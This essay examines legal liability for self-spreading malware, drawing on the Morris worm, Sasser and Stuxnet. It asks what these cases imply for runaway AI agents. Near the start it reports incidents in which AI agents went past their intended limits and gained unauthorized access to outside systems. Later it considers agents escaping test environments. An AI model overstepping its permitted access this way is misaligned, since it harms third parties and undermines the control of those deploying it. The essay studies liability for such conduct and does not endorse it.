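# What the spread of self-propagating malware teaches about liability for runaway AI agents

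## How self-spreading code works and how the law allocates loss

A computer worm is a program that copies itself between computers without anyone having to run it each time. Since the late 1980s, several worms have reached machines their makers did not mean to hit or done more damage than their makers wanted. The legal question is who bears the loss when someone releases code, it spreads further than they intended, and a stranger loses money. The loss may stay with the stranger, or a court may shift it to the person who released the code or to a company whose weak security let it through. An insurer may end up paying in either case.

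In 2026 the same question arose for AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task by taking actions on computers and choosing their own steps. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) cites incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic went past their intended limits and gained unauthorized access to outside systems. A runaway agent is one that acts outside the limits its developer or user set. The developer is the company that builds the model, and the deployer is the person or company that puts it to use; one company can be both. Courts have dealt with self-spreading code since the Morris worm of 1988, so the older cases are the obvious place to look for rules.

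### How a worm spreads

A worm has to find a target, copy itself onto that target, and start the copy running. *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) sorts worms by how they do each of these things. To find targets, a worm can try network addresses in order or at random, work from a list its author prepared, or read the addresses already stored on an infected machine. The Morris worm relied on stored addresses because the internet of 1988 was so sparse that guesses would mostly have missed. To get in, a worm exploits a security flaw or a lax policy in a widely used service. Worms differ most in speed when it comes to starting the copy. Some wait for a person to open an attachment, which can take days, while the fastest exploit a program that is always running, so nobody has to do anything.

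The payload is the part of malware that does the intended work or damage, as distinct from the part that spreads it. A payload might erase files, send spam or give an outsider control of the machine. Weaver and colleagues found that by far the most common payload was none at all, or one that did not work. They explain that a worm can spread with a broken payload but usually not with broken spreading code. Such a worm can still do a good deal of harm through the traffic it creates and the load it puts on machines, as the Morris worm and the 2003 worm Slammer did. A worm's author can therefore truthfully say that the program carried nothing destructive, even if it caused a large loss.

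A payload error that doubles the damage on each machine only doubles the total damage, but the effect of an error in the spreading code grows with each round of copying. Suppose each new copy makes two copies in the minute after it arrives and then stops. One original produces 2 new copies in the first minute, 4 in the second, 8 in the third and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 in the tenth, for a total of 2,047 including the original. If the author had written "one" instead of "two", each minute would add one copy and the total would be 11. If the author had forgotten the instruction to stop, old copies would keep copying, and the total would triple every minute and reach 3¹⁰ = 59,049 after ten minutes.

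Worms slow down as they run out of vulnerable machines. Code Red I, which compromised about 360,000 machines in 2001, took roughly 12 hours to level off. Weaver and colleagues estimate that a faster scanning method would have cut this to under 15 minutes, which is too short for the worm's author or anyone else to notice a mistake and step in.

### Three ways of exceeding the intended scope

Code can exceed its maker's intention in reach, in damage or in kind.

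Excess in reach means the code spreads to more machines than its maker wanted. Weaver and colleagues call the Morris worm "an experiment which escaped". Slammer's speed was an accident of its design. The whole worm fitted into a single packet of data, so only network capacity limited how fast it could send copies.

Excess in damage means that the program harms each machine more than its maker planned. For example, a program meant to go unnoticed might slow a computer until nobody can use it. Excess in reach can cause this, because copies that keep arriving at the same machine use up its processor time.

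Excess in kind means that the code does a kind of thing nobody planned. Worms offer few examples. The closest is SirCam, an email worm that attached random files from the infected computer to its messages, and so sent private documents to strangers. Weaver and colleagues call this "inadvertent espionage". Even here the program only followed its instructions, and a careful reader of the code could have predicted the result.

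The distinction between excess in degree and excess in kind matters in court. Reach and damage are matters of degree, so a judge can ask whether the maker should have foreseen how far a known process would run. When the excess is in kind, the parties argue over whether anyone could have expected that sort of harm at all.

### Criminal and civil fault

The legal concepts below come mostly from American law, and the details vary by state.

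A prosecutor normally has to prove a state of mind. Teaching material from the University of Zurich states that a person who acts without mental fault is generally not criminally liable, except for strict liability crimes. Intent means acting in order to bring about a result, as when someone throws a brick at a shop window to break it. Under many statutes, knowing that the result will follow also counts as intent. Recklessness means recognizing a serious and unjustified risk and going ahead anyway, as when someone drops bricks off a roof for fun while people walk below. When code spreads further than its author intended, the author's criminal liability depends heavily on whether the prosecutor must prove intent to cause the damage or only intent to break in.

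Civil law has a narrow rule for harm to someone other than the intended target. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1321. Transferred Intent*, a model jury instruction, someone who throws a rock at one person and hits another has committed a battery just as if the second person had been the target. The instruction covers only battery and assault, so it doesn't directly help a company harmed by code aimed at someone else's computers.

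Negligence is liability for harm that people cause by failing to take the reasonable care they owed the victim. UCLA Law's *Torts Overview Slides 2023* (2023) list its elements as injury, duty, breach and causation. For example, a shopkeeper who owes customers reasonable care (duty) might mop the floor without putting up a sign (breach), causing a customer to slip (causation) and break a wrist (injury). To establish causation, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024) requires only that the carelessness was "a substantial factor" in the harm. More than one party can meet that test for the same loss, such as whoever wrote a worm and a company that left a known flaw unpatched.

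In negligence, a defendant is generally liable only for the sort of harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) gives the example of a dog, whose owner should know that it can bite and how to prevent it. Courts judge foreseeability by the general sort of conduct at issue and not by reference to specific parties, as Justice Cuéllar noted in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), so the defendant need not have been able to identify the victim. Someone who writes and releases a worm would therefore have a weak defense in arguing that he had never heard of a hospital it reached.

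### When someone else's crime comes in between

A careless defendant will often blame a criminal who acted later and did the actual harm. If the criminal's act relieves the defendant of liability, lawyers call it a superseding cause. A California case about a runaway bulldozer shows when a later crime has that effect, and its facts closely resemble those of escaped code.

In July 1952 a construction firm left two 26-ton bulldozers overnight on a mesa in San Diego County. One had an effective lock, but the second, according to some of the evidence, had only a padlock that did not prevent it from being started. Three young men who had been drinking came to the mesa to race the machines. Two of them started the second bulldozer, drove it around, found they could not stop it, pointed it at a canyon and abandoned it. It went down the hill, crossed a freeway and went through a house, seriously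 injuring the people inside. A retaining wall and a utility pole stopped it after about a mile.

The owners argued that the young men's deliberate misconduct was the real cause. In *Richardson v. Ham* (1955), Justice Traynor rejected the argument. Spectators had been known to climb on the machines, so meddling was foreseeable, and it was one of the hazards that made it careless to leave a bulldozer unlocked. He distinguished an earlier decision that an owner who left the key in a car had no duty to protect people on the road from a thief's bad driving, partly because an owner ordinarily has no reason to expect a thief to drive badly. Someone who meddles with a bulldozer, by contrast, may well be unable to stop it. The court upheld orders for a new trial after a jury had sided with the owners, but it did not find them liable.

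To escape liability under the current California instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025), a defendant must prove that a third party committed a crime or an intentional wrong after the defendant's own conduct, and that the defendant neither knew nor could reasonably have foreseen that another person would be likely to exploit the situation in this way. A company that passes on malware somebody else wrote would want to use this defence, but as such attacks become more common, it becomes harder to prove that the company could not have foreseen them.

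### Liability without personal fault

Strict liability is liability for harm without proof that the defendant was careless. The standard example is blasting. Under the Illinois Courts' jury instruction *Ultrahazardous Activities*, a person who sets off explosives is liable for the injury or damage they cause "regardless of the amount of care used". Courts have kept the category small. According to the instruction's commentary, an Illinois court included the demolition of a five-story building in Chicago, while other courts excluded sandblasting, shipping the chemical acrylonitrile by rail through a city, and making and selling handguns.

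Two of the refusals bear on software. In the sandblasting case, the plaintiff had not shown that a serious risk of injury would remain despite precautions. In the handgun cases, the courts attributed the danger to the use or misuse of the gun, not to its manufacture. An AI developer could likewise argue that proper containment makes agents safe enough and that any danger comes from what a deployer does with them. But *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* presents strict liability as a way to compensate victims when complicated technology makes causation or foreseeability hard to establish, a description that fits AI agents fairly well.

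An employer must also pay for harm an employee does in the course of the job, even when the employer is not at fault. FSU Law's course description for *Torts* calls this vicarious liability. If a delivery driver dents a parked car while making deliveries, the delivery company must pay for the repair even if it chose and trained the driver with care.

Public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the general public shares, such as the use of a road or a river. For example, a factory that pollutes a river commits a public nuisance. Public authorities usually bring the case. A private person can normally sue only over a different kind of harm from the one everyone else suffers, as a fisherman who earns his living from the river might.

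### Purely financial loss, and insurance

A stranger whose computers stop working for a week may lose only income, without any injury or damaged equipment. In many US states, the economic loss rule limits negligence claims for such losses. Justice Cuéllar's opinion in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* is an example. From October 2015, a storage facility near Los Angeles leaked about 100,000 tons of natural gas over four months, and about 15,000 people temporarily moved out of the area. Local businesses, including a martial arts school and a day care, lost customers and sued the gas company. None of the named plaintiffs alleged personal injury or property damage, and the California Supreme Court held that the company owed them no duty in negligence to guard against purely economic loss.

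Cuéllar accepted that foreseeable harm is usually a good reason for liability, but financial harm spreads from one business to the next with no natural stopping point, so courts would have no principled place to draw the line. The main exception is a "special relationship", where a transaction was meant to benefit the plaintiff. A restaurant operator could therefore recover lost income from a contractor who finished renovating the premises late, even though the landlord had hired the contractor. Victims of stray code seldom have such a relationship with its maker. Their claims are stronger if they can show damage to property, though it is debatable whether scrambled data or an unusable computer qualifies.

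Insurance moves the loss again. First-party insurance covers the policyholder's own losses, and third-party insurance covers what the policyholder owes to others. After a car crash, a driver's collision cover pays to repair the driver's own car, and liability cover pays for damage to the other car. A victim who cannot find the culprit, or cannot sue, may still have first-party cover. The big insurance disputes after NotPetya, a destructive 2017 worm, were about first-party cover.

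### How an AI agent differs from a worm

*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, describes an AI agent system as at least one generative AI model and software that gives the model tools for "a range of discretionary actions". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent makes plans, works through many steps with uncertain outcomes, and may delegate tasks to other agents, all with little or no human oversight. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) gives the example of investing, where a plain language model can explain a strategy but an agent can place the trades. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents on the market, in practice counts a system as an agent only if it can change things on a computer and choose its own tools.

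A worm follows fixed rules, so anyone who reads its code can work out what each copy will do, even if its author misjudged how many copies there would be. An agent starts from a goal and chooses its steps as it runs, so nobody can check a list of them beforehand. It also combines tools, other agents and outside data as it runs, so, as Pustozerova and colleagues point out, the conditions behind an incident may never have existed during development or testing. An agent can also reach many machines without copying itself. Excess in kind, which is rare among worms, is therefore a much more serious risk with agents.

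This makes foreseeability in particular harder to establish. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), discussing negligence in the UK, notes that an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt and that its user cannot always foresee them. It predicts that this difficulty will shrink as the harms agents cause become common knowledge. The bulldozer case supports that prediction, because earlier sightings of people climbing on the machines counted against the owners.

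Calling an AI system an "agent" does not settle who pays for the harm it causes. In law, an agent is someone who acts for another by consent, and *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that an AI system cannot enter such a relationship because it requires two legal persons. An employer's liability for a delivery driver therefore does not automatically extend to a company and its software. The superseding-cause defence also fits poorly, because California's instruction concerns a situation that "another person" exploits, and an AI agent is not a person.

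## The Morris worm: convicted for code that outran its author's intention

Robert Tappan Morris was a first-year doctoral student in computer science at Cornell when he released a worm onto the internet on November 2, 1988. The internet was then a group of networks for universities, government laboratories and the military. Morris released the worm from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to disguise its origin. *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's decision on his criminal appeal, describes his goal as showing how weak network security was. According to Stars and Stripes' *Grad student says his mistake let computer worm go haywire* (1990), he told the jury that he wanted to see whether he could write a program that would "spread as widely as possible", and that it spread far faster than he had expected.

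The worm entered machines through flaws in two widely used programs, through settings that let users of one computer into another without a password, and by guessing passwords. It carried no payload. In *A Tour of the Worm*, Seeley found from a reconstruction of the code that the worm deleted only its own files and altered no one else's. Spafford (1989) noted in *The Internet Worm* that the code contained nothing to halt the spread, and thought an accidental release unlikely. Morris meant the worm to travel widely, so its reach was fairly close to what he wanted. He did not want the damage, which came from the number of copies that piled up on each machine.

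### Why one time in seven was too often

Morris knew that several copies of the worm would slow a computer down and eventually crash it. He therefore had the worm check each computer for an existing copy and not install another if the computer reported one. But an administrator could have kept the worm out by programming a computer to falsely report a copy, so Morris made the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported one. He also expected routine shutdowns, which happened every week or two and killed the worm, to clear away the extra copies. According to the Second Circuit, he underestimated how often the worm would check each computer.

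Each extra copy makes attempts of its own, so the one-in-seven rule could keep numbers low only if a copy made fewer than about seven attempts on already infected machines before a shutdown killed it. It would then leave less than one extra copy behind on average. If each copy instead made seven such attempts an hour, the total would double hourly and grow a thousandfold in ten hours. A ratio of one in seventy would have slowed the growth to 10% an hour, which still multiplies the total nearly a thousandfold in three days. Real attempts were frequent. Seeley reports that one site at the University of Utah received almost 150 in a day through the mail program alone.

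Seeley and Spafford, who both studied the code, describe the rule slightly differently from the court. In their accounts, one new copy in seven skipped the check and became "immortal", while the others drew at random to decide which of two copies would quit. Both found other causes of the overload. A copy that lost the draw kept running until it had done a good deal of password guessing. New copies did not inherit the list of machines already infected, so they soon tried to reinfect the machine they had come from. Spafford adds that the check could fail on a heavily loaded computer, where it was most needed, which left some copies running indefinitely.

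Seeley's log for the main computer science machine at Utah shows how quickly the worm could overload a computer. The worm reached it at 8:49 p.m. Pacific time. The load, meaning the average number of jobs waiting to run, was normally between 0.5 and 2 at that hour. By 10:01 it was 16, and five minutes later the machine was unusable. An administrator killed the copies at 10:20, but within 21 minutes reinfection had pushed the load to 27.

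When Morris realized what was happening, he contacted a friend at Harvard, and they sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm. The message took almost two days to arrive because administrators had shut down a gateway on its route to fight the worm. A Cornell commission found that Morris had made "only minimal efforts" to stop the worm and had told nobody in a position of responsibility, according to the findings Comer circulated in *a nice summary of the Cornell report* (1989). The commission also found no evidence that he wanted the worm to replicate uncontrollably.

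### How many machines, and at what cost

Nobody counted the infected machines. Press accounts put the number at about 6,000. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by GAO, which investigates for Congress, examined the source of that figure. MIT had reportedly estimated that the worm infected a tenth of the computers there, and someone had applied that share to the internet's roughly 60,000 computers. This was a poor method because the worm ran on only two makes of computer and other sites did not have the same mix as MIT. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network put the total between 1,000 and 3,000.

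The cost estimates are worse. The same researcher's range ran from $100,000 to $10 million. NASA's Ames Research Center estimated its own loss at $72,500 and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory at $100,000, mostly for staff time, while the Second Circuit mentions installations that spent as little as $200. A computer security industry association claimed $96 million, which the Cornell commission called "grossly exaggerated" and "self-serving". *Viruses Epidemic Here* repeats that figure in its abstract and counts 6,200 infected computers. That implies about $15,500 per machine, which is hard to believe when the worm destroyed no data and some whole installations spent a few hundred dollars.

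Whatever the total, almost all of it was lost working time and computer time. The economic loss rule makes such purely financial losses hard to recover in negligence.

Some people blamed the victims and their suppliers. GAO found lax passwords and part-time administrators with little technical skill, and users reported that several vendors had still not fixed the flaws more than a month later. Spafford compared blaming the sites to blaming an arson victim for not building a fireproof house. He wrote that many sites had no access to the source code and no idea how to modify their systems. In a negligence case, this would be a dispute about breach. His argument is a good defense for the sites, since reasonable care does not require installing every conceivable fix. It is a much weaker defense for a vendor that knew of a flaw and could have repaired it.

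### Intent to enter and intent to damage

Prosecutors were unsure at first whether the case was worth bringing. One told the Los Angeles Times, for its article *Legal Doubts Rise in Computer Virus Case*, that nobody would spend a month trying a complicated case for a misdemeanor, and the available felonies seemed to require more intent. A Justice Department attorney thought that any steps Morris had taken to stop the worm would make criminal intent harder to prove. The obvious statute was the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal law against breaking into computers, but no court had yet applied it to a worm or virus. Prosecutors indicted Morris under it in 1989, and a jury convicted him the next year. He was the first person convicted under the act, according to an FBI history page hosted by MuckRock.

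The provision covered anyone who "intentionally accesses a Federal interest computer without authorization" and by doing so damages information or prevents authorized use, causing a loss of $1,000 or more within a year. Federal interest computers included those of the US government. The main dispute on appeal was whether "intentionally" applied to the damage as well as the entry. If it did, the government had to prove that Morris meant to put the computers out of use.

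Morris argued that "intentionally" applied to both the unauthorized access and the damage, and he had some good evidence. A Senate report described the new offense as aimed at people who "intentionally alter, damage, or destroy" data belonging to someone else, and a House report called it a "malicious damage" felony. The government argued that the comma after "authorization" separated "intentionally" from the clause about damage.

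Courts had often applied this kind of adverb to later phrases regardless of punctuation, so the judges did not think the comma settled the question and looked at how Congress had changed the text. The 1984 version punished anyone who "knowingly" accessed a computer without authorization and "knowingly" damaged information or blocked its use. In 1986 Congress replaced the first "knowingly" with "intentionally" and dropped the second. According to the Senate report, Congress chose "intentionally" to avoid punishing "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access, such as stumbling into another person's files. Because that concern was about access, it gave the judges no reason to apply "intentionally" to damage.

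Morris replied that other parts of the act stated a mental state twice only because they required two different ones, and that Congress needed to state it only once where the same one applied throughout. The argument failed because Congress had used the same word twice in the 1984 text. The Second Circuit admitted that "some isolated language" in the legislative history supported Morris, but held that the government had to prove only an intentional entry. This is a reasonable reading of the text, though it gives little weight to a sentence in the Senate report that described this specific offense.

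Morris also argued that he had at most exceeded his authorization, which this provision did not punish. He had permission to use computers at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, and anyone with such an account could send mail to other machines on the network. The court replied that he had found holes in the mail program and the program for looking up other users, and had used them to get into other machines, which was nothing like either program's intended function. The worm also guessed passwords on machines where he had no account.

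The trial judge sentenced Morris to three years of probation and 400 hours of community service, and ordered him to pay a $10,050 fine and the cost of his supervision. The Second Circuit affirmed the conviction. The criminal case established who was at fault, but the sentence included no payment to the affected sites, which left the cost of the cleanup with the people who did it.

### The three mental states in today's law

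Congress has since divided the offense into three, set out in section 1030(a)(5) of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. They apply to any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which includes practically every machine on the internet.

| Offense | Entry | Damage | Usual maximum for a first offense |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) | None required, but the defendant must knowingly send the code | Intentional | 10 years |
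| (B) | Intentional and unauthorized | Reckless | 5 years |
| (C) | Intentional and unauthorized | No mental state required, but there must be both damage and loss | 1 year |

The longer maximums for (A) and (B) apply only if the offense causes one of several listed harms, such as losses of at least $5,000 within a year or damage to ten or more computers. A worm that spreads out of control will usually cause both. "Damage" includes any impairment to the availability of a system, so making a computer too slow to use counts. "Loss" includes the cost of responding to the offense and restoring the system.

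Offense (A) suits someone who writes a destructive payload. The Ninth Circuit's *15.27 Intentional Damage to a Protected Computer*, a model jury instruction, requires proof that the defendant knowingly sent the code and intentionally caused the impairment. Suppose someone writes a worm to wipe one company's computers and it also wipes a hospital's. The damage to the company is enough for a conviction, because the statute requires only intentional damage to "a protected computer". It is harder to say whether the author also intentionally damaged the hospital's computers. A prosecutor would have a much better argument if the author knew that the worm would reach them. Morris would probably not be convicted under (A), since he had tried to keep the worm from disturbing anyone.

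Morris fits (B) better. Under the Ninth Circuit's *15.28 Reckless Damage to a Protected Computer*, the prosecution must show that the defendant broke in intentionally and caused the damage recklessly. Morris's own safeguard is evidence that he recognized the risk. He had no reason to limit duplicate copies so carefully unless he knew what they would do, and he then weakened the limit to make the worm harder to kill. The Cornell commission similarly found "reckless disregard" of the probable consequences, as Meredith reported in *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm* (1989). His best defense would be that he honestly believed one in seven was low enough. A jury might accept that he miscalculated, which would make him only careless.

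Even then, (C) would apply to him. It keeps the rule from the *Morris* case that a person who breaks in on purpose is criminally liable for the damage, no matter how unexpected it was or how many precautions he took. But the penalty is lower, since the 1986 offense was a felony and a first offense under (C) carries at most a year in prison. Under today's law, a runaway worm's author can be convicted because he entered intentionally, and his state of mind about the damage affects only how severely he is punished.

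The act also lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue the violator for compensation, usually by showing losses of at least $5,000. Victims can recover economic damages without any physical harm, so the economic loss rule does not block their claims. However, the defendant must have committed one of the act's offenses with the mental state it requires, and the U.S. Code rules out suits under the act for "negligent design or manufacture" of software. A victim whose complaint is that somebody wrote or contained a program carelessly has to sue under other law.

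### An author who meant no entry

The ruling in *United States v. Morris* is narrower than it may seem, because Morris meant to enter other people's computers. On appeal, he conceded that he had violated a lesser provision against trespassing in government machines. The court had to decide only whether a conviction also required intent to cause the damage.

If a researcher builds a worm to study on an isolated network and a badly configured cable lets it out, the researcher has not intentionally accessed anyone's computer, so neither (B) nor (C) applies. (A) does not apply either, because the researcher did not intend any damage. The worm might do exactly what Morris's did, and cause the same laboratories the same losses, without any offense under these three provisions. The *Morris* opinion supports this result, since it relied on Congress's wish to spare people whose access was inadvertent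 or careless. The victims could still sue for negligence, but they would again face the economic loss rule.

The opinion also leaves open whether an intention to enter some computers covers entering others by mistake, a question the judges did not need to answer because Morris wanted his worm to go almost everywhere. A company whose AI agent leaves a test environment may resemble the researcher if it expected the agent to stay inside, or an author who enters the wrong computers if it had told the agent to break into a practice target. The company's criminal exposure depends partly on which comparison a court accepts.

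### Sasser: an author who wanted more speed

In spring 2004, the German teenager Sven Jaschan released the Sasser worm, which used a flaw in Windows. DW's *Sasser Worm Maker Gets Light Sentence* (2005) reported that it hit as many as 18 million computers in less than a week and forced some businesses to shut. Police arrested Jaschan seven days after the release, and he confessed. In July 2005, a court in Verden found him guilty of three counts of computer sabotage and four of data manipulation. It gave him a suspended 21-month sentence, with three years of probation and 30 hours of community service.

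Jaschan could not say, as Morris did, that the worm had spread faster than he wanted. Prosecutors asked for two years and the defense for one. Sayer (2005), in *Sasser Worm Creator Sentenced*, reported that the court chose a sentence near the top of that range because Jaschan had put so much energy into better and faster versions and had felt "mischievous glee" when they worked. It suspended the sentence because he had confessed fully and shown that he could change.

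Both men avoided prison, but little should be inferred from that. Jaschan was 17 when he wrote the worm, so the court tried him as a minor. An adult could have faced up to five years in prison, according to Pinsent Masons' *Sasser worm author avoids prison*. Both men were also within reach of the police, unlike the Russian officers whom US prosecutors later indicted over NotPetya.

The largest payment that Sayer's report mentions is the $250,000 Microsoft promised to two informants who had helped identify Jaschan. Securelist's *Verdict in Sasser trial* noted that only four plaintiffs had asked Jaschan for compensation by the time he was sentenced, though the worm had reached millions of computers. A 19-year-old could not have repaid losses on that scale.

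## Stuxnet: a targeted weapon found on computers around the world

Stuxnet was a worm that sabotaged uranium enrichment centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel. A Belarusian antivirus company found it in June 2010, and within months it had turned up in more than 155 countries. Much of what the public knows about its origin comes from *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012), a New York Times article based on 18 months of interviews with unnamed officials. Stuxnet's makers took far more care than Morris to avoid harming strangers, and they largely succeeded, but the worm still infected tens of thousands of computers outside Iran.

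### What it did to the centrifuges

A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed. At Natanz, small industrial computers called controllers ran the valves and motors, and engineers programmed them from ordinary Windows machines. The plant had no internet connection, so the worm had to travel in on a laptop or USB stick, find one of those machines, and load its payload onto a controller from there.

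Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, found two payloads in Stuxnet's code. The older one, which dates from 2007 or earlier, closed valves so that gas pressure built up in the centrifuges. Meanwhile, it replayed 21 seconds of normal sensor readings in a loop, so operators in the control room saw nothing wrong. The newer one, from 2009, sped up the rotors from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes, and about a month later slowed them almost to a stop and sped them up again. A rotor vibrates at certain speeds and can break each time it passes through them. Langner thinks the makers wanted rotors to wear out early, because the sudden loss of hundreds of machines would have led Iranian engineers to the cause.

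According to *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010), Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. That was a lot even for an unreliable centrifuge model. Stuxnet is the most likely explanation, but Langner points out that there is no public information on how many controllers it infected.

### Limits on the damage

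The payload acted only on controllers set up like those at Natanz. In Smithsonian magazine's *Richard Clarke on Who Was Behind the Stuxnet Attack*, Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism chief, said it checked for industrial control software, then for Siemens software, then for a particular Siemens package, and finally for motors from one of two manufacturers. He believed that only Natanz would pass all four checks. The design looked to him like the work of "Washington lawyers" who wanted no collateral damage. The top lawyer at US Cyber Command praised the effort to limit collateral damage and called Stuxnet a model of a responsible attack, according to Federal News Network's *Stuxnet 'responsible' cyber attack*.

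These checks worked. OTbase's *The Stuxnet Story*, a later account by Langner, states that the worm damaged no other control systems. The makers could confine the damage this way because the payload was separate code written for equipment they knew in detail. An AI agent that breaks into a computer has no separate payload to restrict, because it uses the same abilities to get in and to act once inside.

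The worm still caused trouble for some people whose computers it infected. The Belarusian company found it while investigating computers in Iran that kept crashing and restarting, as Zetter recounts in *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World's First Digital Weapon*. In July 2009, an engineer at an Iranian firm called Neda complained on a Siemens forum that every PC at his company had the same software error, which seemed to spread by flash drive. Other owners had to pay staff to find and remove the worm, the same sort of loss that the Morris worm caused.

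The checks also could not stop others from studying and adapting the code. Clarke feared that the United States had given away its best cyberweapon. If someone had reused it against a power station, Stuxnet's makers could have argued that this person's crime was a superseding cause of the damage, but that defense is weak when so many experts predicted the crime. The question has hardly arisen. Langner had expected a wave of imitations, but ten years after Stuxnet's discovery he counted only one confirmed physical attack worth mentioning, on part of Ukraine's power grid in 2015.

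### Limits on the spread

The makers also tried to limit how far the worm travelled. The security company Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* describes three restrictions:

- The worm deleted its files from a USB stick once that stick had infected three computers.
- It copied itself to a stick only if the infection was less than 21 days old.
- It stopped infecting anything after June 24, 2012.

It also could not search the internet for victims. It spread over local networks, on removable drives and inside the Siemens project files that engineers exchange.

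By September 29, 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60,000 in Iran and 40,000 elsewhere. The true total was higher, because Symantec could count only machines that contacted the worm's control servers, and Iran seems to have blocked that traffic in August. *Stuxnet* (2014), by the Russian security company Kaspersky, puts the total in the hundreds of thousands.

The limits Symantec describes were too loose to contain the worm even if they worked perfectly. The cap of three applied to each stick, not to the worm as a whole. If every infected computer passed the worm to one stick, and every stick infected three more computers, new infections would triple each round and the ninth round alone would add 19,683. The cap also did not restrict copying over local networks, and the 21-day rule left plenty of time for the worm to spread in an office where people swap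 files every day. The security writer Bruce Schneier, who wondered why such a targeted worm was "so sloppily targeted", suggested a programming mistake as one reason the limits had not held.

The expiry date came too late to limit the spread. The makers compiled the first self-spreading version on June 22, 2009, and the versions Symantec studied were set to expire three years later, in June 2012. Clarke suggested that the expiry had failed because people with pirated software set their clocks back, but he said this before that date had arrived. Good Morning America's *Stuxnet Beware Cyber War Boomerang* gives an expiry date in 2009 instead, and argues that the designers took these controls less seriously than the attack.

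The history of the code supports that criticism. The earliest known version could spread only when someone opened an infected Siemens project file. The 2009 version could copy itself to machines that had no Siemens software, which Langner takes as a sign that the makers had lost direct access to the people who worked on the plant's systems. In March 2010 the makers added a method that infected a computer as soon as someone viewed the contents of an infected USB stick. Of the infections it could trace, Symantec attributes 69% to that version. The makers gave up some control to make the worm more likely to get through, as Morris did when he weakened his own worm's check on duplicate copies so that administrators could not use it to block the worm.

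### Did it escape from Natanz or spread on the way in?

According to Sanger's sources, the spread was an accident. In the summer of 2010, shortly after the attackers had sent a new version into Natanz, senior officials told President Obama that the worm had got out. They said an error in the code had let it spread to an engineer's computer while the computer was connected to the centrifuges. When the engineer left the plant and went online, the worm did not detect that it was outside Natanz and began copying itself around the world. One of the officials thought the Israelis had modified the code, and Vice President Biden agreed, saying, "They went too far." Sanger wrote that it was unclear who had made the error.

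In an interview for WGBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012), Sanger said he and his colleagues had first assumed intelligence officials released the worm outside the plant, hoping it would get inside. He had come to think that he and his colleagues "had it backward".

Evidence from the worm supports his original assumption. Each time Stuxnet infected a computer, it added the time and the computer's name and network to a log it carried with it, so every copy held a record of its route. Symantec collected 3,280 copies and traced about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones at five organizations, all with a presence in Iran. Kaspersky later identified the five from their network names. Foolad Technic, Behpajooh, Neda and Control-Gostar Jahed were industrial automation companies. The fifth was probably Kalaye Electric, which made centrifuges. According to Zetter, the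 attackers chose outside companies linked to the nuclear program so that their employees would unwittingly carry the worm into the plant.

Kaspersky also traced the largest outbreak. The worm infected a computer at Behpajooh on March 23, 2010. A month later it reached a network that probably belonged to Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steelmaker, which had links to dozens of other firms. By July this outbreak had reached companies in Russia and Belarus. Symantec researcher Liam O'Murchu concluded from the logs that every infection had originated outside Natanz, as Grooten reported in *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets* (2014).

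Other details count against Sanger's version. *Another Stuxnet Post* (Schneier, 2012) quotes Larry Constantine, who had helped design Siemens programming tools. Constantine objected that the code on the controllers was only the payload and contained no copy of the worm, so an engineer could not have caught it by connecting a laptop to them. He later conceded he might have some details wrong, and he was certainly wrong that the worm was never widespread, but this objection is a good one. Sanger also puts the loss of nearly 1,000 centrifuges a few weeks after the worm became public in 2010, while Albright and colleagues place a loss of that size at least several months earlier.

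The logs are also incomplete. They cover perhaps an eighth of the infections Symantec counted, and Symantec warned that so small a sample could distort the pattern. A starting point outside Natanz doesn't prove that the worm never escaped from the plant, since a copy that went in from Behpajooh and left on an engineer's laptop would still show Behpajooh as its origin. But Kaspersky's route from Behpajooh through the steelmaker explains the worldwide spread without an escape from Natanz, and Sanger's sources may have had reasons to prefer another story. Langner wrote in response to the article that the story of an Israeli bug "makes little sense" and looked like an attempt by one source to blame somebody else for a side effect of the design. The logs are still better evidence than the recollections of anonymous officials, some of whom had been responsible for the operation.

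### Accident or accepted risk

If Sanger's sources are right, Stuxnet's makers meant the worm to stay inside one plant but made a programming mistake. A company that found the worm on its network could complain of ordinary negligence, arguing that the makers had not tested their code carefully enough. In a criminal case, the makers could argue that they never intended to enter that company's computers, an issue the *Morris* decision left open.

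Stuxnet's creators would find it harder to defend themselves if the worm spread to other companies before it reached its target. In that case, they deliberately infected five organizations to reach a sixth, using code that would copy itself to whatever those organizations' computers and USB sticks touched, and the wider spread resulted from that method. The limits they built into the worm show that they recognized the risk, just as Morris's check for existing copies shows that he did. In a dispute over recklessness, they would have to argue that the risk was small or justified. That argument is respectable, because the payload checks worked well and the prospect of a nuclear-armed Iran worried them greatly.

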